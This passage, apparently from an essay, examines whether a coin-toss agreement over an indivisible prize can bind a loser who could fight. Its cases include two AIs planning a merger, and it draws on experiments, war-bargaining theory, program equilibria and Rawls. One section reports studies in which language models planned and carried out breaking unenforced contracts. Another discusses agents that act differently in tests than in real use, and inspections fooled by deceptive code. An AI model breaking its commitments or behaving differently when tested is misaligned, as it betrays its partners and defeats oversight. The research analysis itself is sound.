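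Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to every violation of independence. In Raiffa's urn example, some people plan to gamble for $5 million if they draw a white ball, but prefer the certain $1 million once they have drawn it. If they wanted to avoid risk or regret, gambling now would preserve no benefit from the chance they had of drawing an orange ball, so they should take the million, and should have planned to. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends sticking to the original plan even then. Bradley and Stefánsson's narrower position is easier to defend, because it gives the agent a reason to keep its plan that doesn't depend on having made it.

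Someone who values chances for their own sake may turn down a free benefit. Thoma imagines tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, with the option of adding free extra candy if the friend on the left wins. Someone who cares enough about equal prospects might decline, although the extra candy would leave nobody worse off. Thoma worries that if such attitudes are beyond criticism, rationality can't even require people to prefer a larger chance of something good to a smaller one. Parties designing a merged agent can deal with this by choosing a rule whose score rises with each party's expected utility. The multiplying rule meets this condition whenever neither party's expected utility is zero.

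### Karl's side of the bargain

All three replies concern the plans and values of a single decision-maker. They can stop a merged agent from tossing again, but Karl is a separate party, and the dam is worth 0.2 to him whether Ruth won it fairly or not. He might accept the result if he valued fair chances for their own sake, like the responder who accepts a share of zero because she had a chance at the whole pie, but the merger doesn't give him that value.

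Resolve could even make matters worse. If Karl can keep his crews and Ruth would honor a loss, his best plan from the start is to agree to the toss and fight if he loses, and if he is resolute, he will carry out that plan. It is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.48 = 0.74 to him, compared with 0.6 for keeping the agreement.

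## What people do once they know the result of a fair draw

In Machina's example, Benjamin asks for another toss, and his mother replies that he has already had his chance. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, tested whether people stand by a fair draw as firmly as she does. Subjects who had given two families equal chances usually changed the odds after learning part of the result.

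### Twenty tickets for two families

The 702 subjects, students at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer handed out ten tickets and the subject handed out ten more. The experimenters then drew one ticket, and the family holding it received $10. Subjects saw photographs of possible recipients but never learned which family was which, so they had no reason to favor either.

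Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A subject who wants equal chances gives two to A and eight to B, so that each family has ten. She then learns that one of her own tickets has won, but not which one. Family B now has an 80% chance of winning. She can leave her tickets where they are or hand them out again, perhaps five to each family.

Giving five to each changes the odds she started with, even though it looks fair at that point. The draw picks one of family A's eight tickets from the computer 40% of the time, and one of its five tickets from her 25% of the time. Family A's overall chance is therefore 65%, and B's is 35%. The mother's second toss shifts the odds towards Benjamin in the same way.

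In one version of the experiment, 71 subjects made eight allocations. The experimenters then returned to the last four and unexpectedly let subjects revise those where one of their own tickets had won. Subjects changed 68% of these allocations, usually to an even split of their own tickets. Across four versions with 239 subjects, the most common pattern, at 44% of cases, was to equalise the families' overall chances and later switch to an even split. In another 17%, subjects equalised the overall chances and left them alone, as a resolute person would.

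In most rounds, the news only made one family more likely to win. In the last round, the computer gave all ten of its tickets to one family. A subject who had evened the chances had given all of her tickets to the other family, so when she heard that one of her tickets had won, she knew which family had won, just as the mother does. Subjects still changed 68% of their allocations in that round, compared with 65% to 76% in the previous three.

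Carelessness alone does not explain these choices. The experimenters offered some subjects a larger prize for giving all their tickets to the family they had treated less favorably. Subjects turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases, and an extra $5, half the value of the prize, in 47%. After revising their allocations, they turned down the 10 cents in 67% of cases.

People may be less attached to randomising when nobody else is involved. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, studied why people mix two gambles instead of choosing one, and found that fewer than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing. The two experiments differ too much to compare closely, but they suggest that fairness is a stronger reason to draw lots than any reason people have to randomise when only they are affected.

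### A lapse or a rule

Subjects may have switched because they wanted equal overall chances all along but lapsed when they learned the result, like someone who tries a drug intending to stop and then keeps taking it. Or they may have been following a rule of equalising whatever chances are still open. Someone who follows this rule sees no conflict between her two choices, because she applies the same rule both times. Several subjects explained their revisions with remarks such as "Same as before", and none mentioned any tension.

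Andreoni and colleagues separated the explanations by letting subjects give up the option to revise. Someone who expects to lapse should want to give it up, whereas someone who follows the rule should want to keep it. After four practice rounds, 72 subjects chose to give up the option 41% of the time, chose to keep it 30% of the time, and said they didn't care the other 29% of the time.

By themselves, these totals suggest a lapse. But subjects who had switched both times in practice, from equal overall chances to an even split, gave up the option to revise only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, although they had little need to restrain themselves. Andreoni and colleagues think many of them just wanted to avoid answering the same question twice. When subjects deliberately kept the option, they used it 85%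 of the time.

Convenience is probably only part of the explanation. When subjects could bind themselves, they switched from equal overall chances to an even split in 17% of cases, down from 37%, and stuck with equal overall chances in 35%, up from 17%. Some people who would otherwise have switched must have been willing to give up the option. Andreoni and colleagues accept that a minority of their subjects lapse.

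They also asked 46 other subjects to write down how they wanted to allocate the tickets if one of theirs had won, before they knew whether one had. Someone who wants equal overall chances should repeat her first allocation, because it already determines which family wins with each of the 20 tickets. Someone who follows the rule should ask for an even split.

| What subjects did | Surprise chance to revise | Plan written in advance |
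|---|---|---|
| Equalised overall chances at first | 67% | 66% |
| Ended with an even split of their own tickets | 53% | 57% |
| Ended with equal overall chances | 15% | 16% |

The plans are better evidence for the rule than the choices about binding oneself. These subjects had not heard any news that could tempt them to abandon an earlier aim, yet they planned to do what others did when the news surprised them.

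Subjects may have failed to notice that the plan undid their first allocation. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether the rule is a considered view or a mistake about the odds. They found a similar pattern when subjects divided prize money instead of tickets, which makes the arithmetic easier, so confusion is unlikely to explain everything. Even if people knowingly endorse the rule, following it may not be rational, because a subject who first wanted equal chances has still planned to give one family a 65% chance.

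Andreoni and colleagues expect the same pattern in public policy. Voters might at first think it fair if everyone can buy health insurance at a reasonable price while healthy. Once some of the uninsured fall ill, the same voters may want insurers to ignore existing illnesses, a policy that gives healthy people less reason to buy insurance early.

A merged agent that learned fairness from these subjects would be a poor choice for the paperclip and staple AIs. It would insist on a fair draw, plan from the start to draw again, and object to any device that prevented a second draw. The AIs could at least discover this before they merged by asking the agent for its plans.

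### When the decision-maker has a stake

The students in San Diego had nothing to gain from either family's success. Andreoni and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on similar changes of mind, by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, in which the players divided money between themselves. After chance favored one of them, players revised their choices only moderately often. It is hard to say how much fairness contributed to these revisions, since a player with money at stake may also be returning a favor or finding excuses to keep more.

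Other experiments tested whether people will give up some of their own chances to be fair. In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) put 152 students at the University of Maryland into pairs and had one member of each pair divide 100 tokens between the two in six tasks. In the ordinary task the tokens were worth money, but in some of the others they were chances to win a prize that only one of the pair could get. As with the brothers and their Super Bowl ticket, a person who cares only about equal results has no reason to share those chances.

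Concern for equal results could not explain the behavior of most people who gave money in the ordinary task. People who gave more in that task were also more likely to equalize chances in the other tasks, but people generally gave up less when the other person would get only a chance of money. In *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) also found that a substantial fraction of subjects shared chances even when the other person's win meant their own loss, though subjects shared less in that case than when both could win. Both experiments suggest that people care partly about chances and partly about results, as Saito's formula allows.

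The people receiving the chances had no say in these experiments. *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2006) reports games in which players could refuse. In one game, two players want different agreements but both do badly if they reach none. Players responded to a proposal for a fair draw much as they did to a proposal for an equal split. In another game, where a random draw made the offer, players accepted an unequal result more readily if the draw was unbiased than if it favoured one side. So a fair draw can make a bad result easier to accept, although turning down an offer is a much weaker form of resistance than going back to war.

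### When the loser can fight

Two laboratory experiments come closer to Ruth and Karl's position. In the first, *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), pairs of students competed for a prize of 100 francs, the laboratory's currency. Each could spend francs to improve their chance of winning, and neither got back what they spent. One player was stronger and got a better chance for each franc than the other did. Some pairs could avoid the contest by agreeing to a fair coin toss, whose result the computer enforced.

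When the stronger player had a 60% chance of winning a fight, the fight was theoretically worth 36 francs to that player after costs and the coin toss was worth 50, so both players should have chosen the coin. They did so in 63% of rounds. When the stronger player had an 80% chance, the fight was worth 64 francs, so that player should always have refused the coin, but pairs still used it in 40% of rounds. Having the coin available also saved money. The prize minus both players' fighting costs averaged about 76 francs in both cases with the coin, compared with 45 and 55 francs, respectively, without it.

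Players in that experiment could not reject the toss after losing it. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) removed that restriction by letting either player refuse the result and start the contest. Its 198 students played 30 rounds in fixed pairs, with both players equally strong. According to standard theory, each player in a contest would spend 25 francs for an even chance of winning 100, so fighting was worth 25 francs on average, while accepting a loss was worth nothing. A player who cared only about the money in that round should therefore have fought after every lost toss, but most losers did not.

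| How the toss came about | Rounds with a toss | Losing players who accepted | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer always tossed | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both players had to choose it, at no cost | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both had to choose it and pay 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Losers were more likely to accept the coin toss when the players had paid to use it, but choosing it freely made almost no difference. Kimbrough and colleagues think payment helped mainly because players who are willing to pay are also more willing to cooperate, and each can see that the other has paid. They suggest that people who design ways to settle conflicts should make sure the parties invest something in the process. But the fee also discouraged most pairs from using the coin, so it led to more fighting overall. A fee would be more useful for finding out who is likely to keep an agreement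 than for getting hostile parties to make one.

In the version with the fee, five of the 46 pairs never tossed the coin in the rounds that Kimbrough and colleagues analysed, yet they kept an average of more than 90 francs of the prize between them because neither player spent much on fighting. If both players spend one franc, the contest is itself a fair draw that costs almost nothing. But either player could greatly improve their odds by spending a little more, so this outcome also depends on both players holding back.

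The 58% of losers who accepted a toss they had not chosen may have done so to earn more in later rounds, without caring about fairness. Two players who always accept the result average 50 francs a round each, twice what they can expect from fighting, so a player can gain by accepting one loss if the other will do the same next time. Kimbrough and colleagues left the last round out of these figures because behavior changed near the end, though their main results did not depend on the cutoff. Karl's situation is most like that last round, because he has no later toss in which Ruth could accept a loss in return. His loss of the valley is also far greater than a dollar.

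## Why the losing party breaks the agreement, and what would stop it

Most of the students who lost a coin toss accepted the result, even though fighting would have paid them more in that round. Ruth can't count on Karl to do the same when the prize is a whole valley. Political scientists know her problem well, because states often fight over things they could have settled peacefully.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why two sides fight when both would be better off reaching the same outcome without the costs of fighting. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if the first side would win a war with probability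 p, and the war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, both prefer peace whenever the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

The argument assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle make war rational, but doubted that this explains many wars. Rulers can usually bring money or some other issue into the bargain. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

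### The same odds without the war

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery. If the first side wins with probability p and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, war is worth p(1 − d) to the first side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the second. Drawing lots at the same odds is worth p and 1 − p, so both sides do better than in a war. This holds even for sides that enjoy taking risks, because the draw gives them the same gamble without the destruction.

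Here are the values for an even fight that would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1:

| What happens | Value to the winner of the draw | Value to the loser of the draw | Value to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight without a draw | – | – | 0.4 |
| They draw, and the loser accepts | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| They draw, and the loser fights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the lottery, both sides prefer it to fighting, provided the loser will accept the result. But once a side has lost, accepting is worth 0 to it and fighting is worth 0.4, so it fights. Both sides can foresee this, and a lottery followed by a fight is worth no more to them than fighting at once, so they have no reason to hold one. If the delay would give one side time to arm, the other has a reason to refuse.

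Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can save legal fees by going to an arbitrator, as long as their chances are about the same as in court. If the loser can still sue afterwards, the firms save nothing. On this account, the obstacle to peace is that nobody can hold the loser to the result. Fearon had listed three reasons why rational states might fight: private information, indivisible prizes and the inability to make binding commitments. Powell treats the second as a case of the third.

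### When a loser accepts the result

A small change to Powell's model shows what it would take to make the loser comply. Let the prize be worth 1, and let p′ be the loser's chance of winning a fight after the draw. Fighting costs the loser c whether it wins or not, and a loser who fights also suffers a penalty K. Accepting the result is worth 0 and fighting is worth p′ − c − K, so the loser complies if

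p′ ≤ c + K.

With p′ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a fight without a penalty is again worth 0.4, so the penalty has to be at least 0.4. Without a penalty, the loser complies only if its chance of winning a fight is 10% or less. A smaller penalty is enough for a loser who gets something out of losing. For example, the dam is worth 0.2 to Karl and a fight is worth 0.48, so a penalty of 0.28 is enough for him.

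This condition assumes that a fight ends instantly. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) studies what changes when each side holds part of the prize while the fighting lasts. The Tamil Tigers, for example, held territory for more than two decades before they lost Sri Lanka's civil war. In the model, a state that cares less about the distant future than its rival may fight even if it is certain to lose. So a party that still occupies the valley when it loses the toss may resist even if p′ is zero. Ruth and Karl can avoid this by both leaving the valley before they toss.

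### Drawing only for what a fight would destroy

If the parties can divide the prize, they can reduce the loser's incentive to fight by drawing for only part of it. In the even fight, each side could keep 0.4 for certain and draw for the remaining 0.2. The winner ends up with 0.6 and the loser with 0.4, so before the draw each side expects 0.5, the same as in a draw for everything. The loser gains nothing by fighting, because a fight is also worth 0.4. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, meaning that no party can gain by breaking it at any stage, even without outside enforcement. If the parties want the loser to be strictly better off complying, they can keep 0.41 each and draw for 0.18.

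This works at any odds. Each side keeps what a fight would be worth to it, which is p(1 − d) for one and (1 − p)(1 − d) for the other. Those shares add up to 1 − d, so the lottery decides only the remaining d, the amount a fight would destroy. The parties can therefore safely leave more to chance when a fight would be more destructive.

Parties who can divide the whole prize this finely could split it in half. The smaller draw is more useful when only part of the prize is indivisible, as when two heirs inherit farmland and one house. A smaller draw doesn't help the paperclip and staple AIs, because each needs 60% of the universe and gets nothing from a smaller share.

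The arrangement can also fail if winning makes the winner much stronger. Suppose the extra 0.2 includes high ground that raises the winner's chance in a fight from 50% to 80%. Attacking is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the winner, more than the 0.6 it already holds. Powell traces several kinds of war to such sudden shifts. In one version of the model, a state that cares enough about the future attacks now if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 25 percentage points. The rising state would promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could enforce that promise later.

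### Draws that need no enforcement

Some draws hold without any of these measures. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. Going first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each. They toss a coin, and the loser waits without being forced to, because the winner is already moving and going too would cause a crash.

The coin flip determines which of two stable outcomes occurs. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The crossing has one such equilibrium in which the first driver goes and the second waits, and another in which they swap roles.

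The economist Robert Aumann introduced a concept in 1974 that covers draws like this one. In a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of actions with known probabilities and tells each party its own part. No party, having heard its part, can gain by doing something else while the others do theirs. If P(a, b) is the probability that the device picks a for the first party and b for the second, and u is the first party's utility, the condition for the first party is

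Σ_b P(a, b)·u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(a, b)·u(a′, b), for every action a and every alternative a′.

The second party has a matching condition. At the crossing, the device picks either "go, wait" or "wait, go", each with probability ½. A driver who hears "wait" compares ½ × 0 for waiting with ½ × (−10) for going, and waits.

The draw for Powell's indivisible prize fails this test, because the loser gets 0 by yielding and 0.4 by fighting. If fighting took 0.6 from each side instead of 0.1, an even fight would be worth −0.1, and the dispute would resemble the crossing. For example, if two nuclear powers tossed a coin for an island, the loser would have no reason to start a war over it. But if the loser stayed on the island anyway, the winner would have no reason to start a war either. In cases like this, the coin toss settles the dispute only as long as each side expects the other to accept the result.

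### What AI agents do when nobody enforces a deal

In 2026, several groups tested whether language models keep agreements they could profit from breaking. Shi, Zhang and colleagues report in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) that nine models departed from a public announcement in 56.6% of the one-off games they played. But the experimenters had written the announcements, so the models may not have regarded them as their own promises.

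In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues recorded three models' private plans, announcements and actions separately over ten rounds. When the models departed from an announcement, they had usually planned to. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, so two AIs from different developers might disagree about whether they had made a deal.

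*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts models in a position closer to that of a party who has just learned the result of a draw. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played customers or suppliers under an 11-week contract that nobody enforced. Their partner was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as they kept theirs. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the 90% rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return.

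Sajja and colleagues had told the models only to maximise their own utility, so these rates don't show how the same models behave when their users want them to be trustworthy. When the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and the models earned less.

Even a willing agent can promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes language-model agents that promise more than their deployment allows, so their promises are empty from the start. An AI that promised to honor a lottery's result for a century would be in this position if its developer could replace it next month.

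### Judges and contracts in code

The familiar remedy is a third party that punishes whoever breaks the agreement. It must be strong enough to impose the penalty, know the terms and which party broke them, and have no wish to take the prize for itself.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that the form of the contract matters as well. In a game that Wyse, Bustos and colleagues designed for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two copies of a model cross a board of colored squares, spending a chip of the right color on each step. Each has chips the other lacks, so they can promise to spend chips on each other's later moves. Six models, most small or fairly old, failed to honor 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures happened because a player had run out of chips.

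When the players could write their agreement as code that made the payments automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each turn, were less useful. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a code contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract. Players with an ordinary-language contract relied on it too heavily and made too few of the extra trades they still needed.

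*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played four games in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. On the scale below, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see the partner's record and the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
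| Players see only the partner's own record | 32% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can let a mediator act for them | 70% |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated meetings, mediators, agreed payments and the fuller of the two kinds of record can each support full cooperation at every stage of play, but universal defection remains an equilibrium. The contracts did best partly because the game's software carried out the payments and the players couldn't attack it. The paperclip and staple AIs would first have to find an enforcer stronger than either of them, and they have nothing to pay each other with.

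### Giving up power before the draw

Parties can also lower p′, the loser's chance of winning a later fight. AIs rely on this when they hand over their power, then toss a coin, and only then build the merged agent.

Ruth and Karl have to transfer crews to a joint force that will serve whoever wins. Disarming equally isn't enough, because if each disbands nine-tenths of their crews, they are as evenly matched as before, and the cost of fighting may even have fallen. Suppose each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of all the crews taking part. If Ruth and Karl each keep a fraction k of their own crews, the loser's share is k/2 and the winner has the rest. With a fighting cost of 0.1 and no penalty, the loser complies if k/2 ≤ 0.1, so each has to hand over at least 80% of their crews.

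Whoever hands over first takes a risk. If Karl gave up all his crews at once, Ruth could seize the valley without a toss. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a form of disarmament that avoids this. The players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next.

In the valley, Karl and Ruth could hand their crews over to the joint force in stages. Assume that the prize is worth 1, as before, and that the joint force stays out of any fight before the toss. Waiting for the toss is worth 0.5 to Ruth, and attacking is worth her chance of winning minus 0.1, so she has no reason to attack until her chance exceeds 60%. Karl can therefore hand over a third of his crews, which leaves Ruth with exactly 60% of the crews outside the joint force. She then hands over a third of hers, and they are even again. After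 four rounds, each has (2/3)⁴ of their crews left, or just under 20%, and they can toss the coin.

Not every dispute allows such a schedule, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that determining whether a given dispute does is computationally hard in general. The parties may also hide some of their forces or rebuild them later. Whoever commands the joint force before the toss might keep control of it afterward.

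A loser who can no longer fight also can't make the winner keep any promises. If the agreement entitles Karl to a yearly payment after he loses, Ruth can stop paying him once he has given up the power to resist the dam. Complete surrender is therefore safest when the winner owes the loser nothing after the draw.

### Penalties and later draws

Each party could leave a deposit worth 0.4 with a custodian and forfeit it if they lose the lottery and then fight. This works only if each party owns something it values apart from the prize. An AI that cares only about filling 60% of the universe with staples, for example, has nothing to deposit.

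Penalties work least well against strong losers, who may win the fight and escape punishment. If only a defeated rebel pays the penalty, the loser complies when p′ ≤ c + (1 − p′)K. At even odds and a fighting cost of 0.1, K has to be 0.8 instead of 0.4. If the loser would win with probability 0.8, K has to be 3.5 times the value of the prize.

Repeated dealings can provide a penalty without a custodian. Suppose the parties draw for a new prize every year, with probability δ that there will be another year. If anyone refuses a result, they fight over every later prize. A loser who accepts gets 0 this year and expects 0.5 in each later year. A loser who refuses gets 0.4 this year and 0.4 in each later year. The expected number of later years is δ/(1 − δ), so the loser accepts if

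0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.4,

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. The loser must expect at least four more draws on average.

Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Folk theorems show that repetition can support a wide range of outcomes among patient players, including honoring every draw and fighting every year. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. A full merger is another example. Once the parties have put all their power into one agent, they will never meet again as separate parties, so the loser has no later draws to protect.

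A good reputation with others might replace repeated dealings with the same partner. But Wyse and colleagues suspect that AI agents may lack stable reputations, because people can start and stop them at will. The agents that Tewolde and colleagues tested also failed to reward good behavior when they could see a partner's record, cooperating less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

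### Programs that read each other's code

Ruth would have little to fear if she could see before the toss exactly what Karl would do after losing. A state can't offer that kind of assurance, because its next government may think differently, but software might. In a program game, each party submits a program that reads the other party's program and then acts on its owner's behalf. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither party could do better by submitting a different one.

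Both parties could submit the same short program, which tosses the coin and accepts the result if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise fights. If both submit it, the draw goes ahead and is worth 0.5 to each party. If Karl instead submits a program that would fight after a loss, Ruth's program detects the difference and fights at once, so he gets only 0.4. If he submits the shared program and loses the toss, he might still want to fight, but by then the program controls his crews.

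Adam Kalai and colleagues proved the commitment folk theorem in 2010. It shows that in a game between two parties, commitments that depend on each other can support any feasible outcome, including a lottery, as long as each party gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the example, this covers every draw that gives each side a 40% to 60% chance of winning.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these draws the parties will hold, and the power to commit can cause a fight. Ruth could submit a program that fights unless she gets a 59% chance. Karl's best reply is to accept 41%, since fighting is worth only 0.4 to him. But if Karl submits the same kind of program at the same time, they fight. They also fight if both submit programs that always fight, and neither can gain by changing programs alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti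 and colleagues, 2026) shows that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium in this way when the players submit programs.

Requiring identical programs is fragile, because one differing character is enough to start a fight. Researchers have designed sturdier programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program, which Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Without that 1%, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

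Another program cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. A short enough proof of S would make both of them cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so it can prove S, and both programs find the proof.

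#### What the other party can't see

These methods work only if the code reveals how the program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that programs add no new pure-equilibrium outcomes if each party can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other party but acts differently. In that case, Ruth and Karl go back to fighting and get 0.4 each.

Testing the programs doesn't solve this. Ruth could watch Karl's program accept a thousand simulated losses, but he might have written it to fight after a real one. Tests deter him only if the program can't distinguish them from the real draw.

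Ngo's worry about uninterpretable neural networks applies here too. Ruth could read every number in Karl's network without learning what it would do after losing. She could check whether two networks are identical by comparing their numbers, but a match would show only that both parties were using the same agent, not that the agent would accept a loss.

Two papers have language models work with readable code instead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write strategies in Python, and each strategy receives the other's code before it acts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has a language model interpret the other side's code rather than relying on a formal proof about it. Either approach could let two AIs make commitments without revealing their networks, but an interpreter that is only approximately right may still miss a clause written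 to mislead it.

Two AIs might do better to enforce the agreement with a short program instead of their own networks. The program would take control of both sides' factories, toss the coin and give everything to the winner. The AIs would have to check the program, the machine it runs on and the source of the coin toss, but they wouldn't need to understand each other's goals. They would also need inspections, as states do, to make sure that neither had kept any factories outside the program's control.

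## Whether an agreement made in ignorance binds those it disappoints

Inspections and shared code might force Karl to put up with the dam, but whether he owes that to Ruth is a separate question. Philosophers and economists have argued about a version of it since the 1950s. They imagine people choosing the rules of their society before any of them knows who will be rich, talented or healthy. Each set of rules is then a lottery over positions in society, and some people will draw bad ones.

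The philosopher John Rawls called this imaginary meeting the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their personal characteristics, and commit to the principles they agree on. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about which principles those would be.

### An equal chance of being anyone

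Harsanyi had used the same idea before Rawls, though not the name. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be at best a minor official under socialism. That is only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the man has to choose as if he were equally likely to end up in anybody's place. In a society of n people, he has a 1/n chance of each position, so his expected utility is

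(1/n)·u₁ + (1/n)·u₂ + … + (1/n)·uₙ.

This is the average utility of the society's members, so an expected-utility maximiser picks the society where the average is highest. Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums did not specify the weights, but here everyone gets the same weight.

Rawls thought the parties would instead follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Harsanyi objected with the case of a doctor who has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under maximin, the doctor would give the dose to the cancer patient, because that patient is worse off.

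Rawls also objected to assigning probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid it. Someone offered either $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if the candidate loses has to pick one, and the choice shows which result they think is at least as likely as the other. On this view, people who follow maximin act as if the worst result were almost certain.

Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls deliberately left out probabilities to protect the separateness of persons, so his dispute with Harsanyi was never a technical one about decision theory. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects the equal-chance assumption that a later argument borrows from Harsanyi. None of this affects Ruth and Karl's case, because they know the odds of their coin toss.

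### The strains of commitment

Rawls had a second argument, which matters more to merged agents. *Strains of commitment* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) describes the parties as permanently consigning the people they represent to one scheme of cooperation. Rawls therefore held that the parties must be able to honor their agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Anyone who signs knowing that they could not live with a bad result has not acted in good faith.

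In *The Strains of Commitment*, Waldron (2015) explains how this counts against average utility. A society that maximises the average may take away some people's liberty or property to give larger benefits to others, and the principle sets no limit on the burden those people have to bear. If that burden could be intolerable, the parties must reject the principle, however likely they are to escape the burden. Waldron points out that this argument does not depend on maximin, which most commentators find unconvincing as a rule of rational choice.

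An agreement that favors the worst-off can also disappoint people who are better off. Harsanyi thought that if the original position had really happened, anyone except the worst-off person could reasonably complain about an ancestor who had given the worst-off too much priority. A patient who dies because the antibiotic went to someone with only months to live has also lost a great deal.

### The Meeting Game

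The economist Ken Binmore thinks the answer depends on enforcement. In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), he argues that the parties should maximise total utility if an outside power will enforce their agreement, and should equalise their gains if nobody will.

The Meeting Game shows the difference. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński (2025) takes the game from one of Binmore's books. Adam and Eve want to meet and can choose among ten locations. The table gives their payoffs at five of them and how much each player gains over not meeting.

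| Result | Adam | Eve | Average | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 5 | 22 | 30 | 26 | 18 | 28 |
| Location 6 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| Location 7 | 34 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 20 |
| Location 8 | 40 | 18 | 29 | 36 | 16 |
| Location 9 | 44 | 8 | 26 | 40 | 6 |
| They fail to meet | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two people, whom Binmore calls John and Oskar, must agree on a location before a fair coin decides who will be Adam and who will be Eve. Location 8 is worth 29 to each of them on average, the highest of the ten locations, and location 6 is worth 27. If someone will enforce the agreement, both prefer location 8.

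Maximin favors location 6, where the smaller payoff is 26. The strains of commitment don't clearly rule out either location. Eve's 18 at location 8 is much better than the 2 she gets on her own, so it is hard to call it an unbearable burden.

Suppose the coin has landed and Oskar is Eve. Location 8 gives him 18, but a new toss would be worth 29, so he wants to toss again. If John becomes Eve on the second toss, he has the same reason to ask for a third. Binmore sees nothing to stop whoever loses from calling for another toss unless the agreement is enforced.

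#### From free reopening to equal gains

Here is Binmore's argument with the numbers from the Meeting Game filled in:

1. John and Oskar may agree on one location if John turns out to be Adam and another if he turns out to be Eve. Before the toss, each values the agreement at the average of his gains in the two cases.
2. If John's gains in the two cases differ, one of them is below his average, and he will ask for another toss whenever he gets it. The same is true of Oskar. An agreement therefore lasts only if each of them gains the same whichever way the coin lands.
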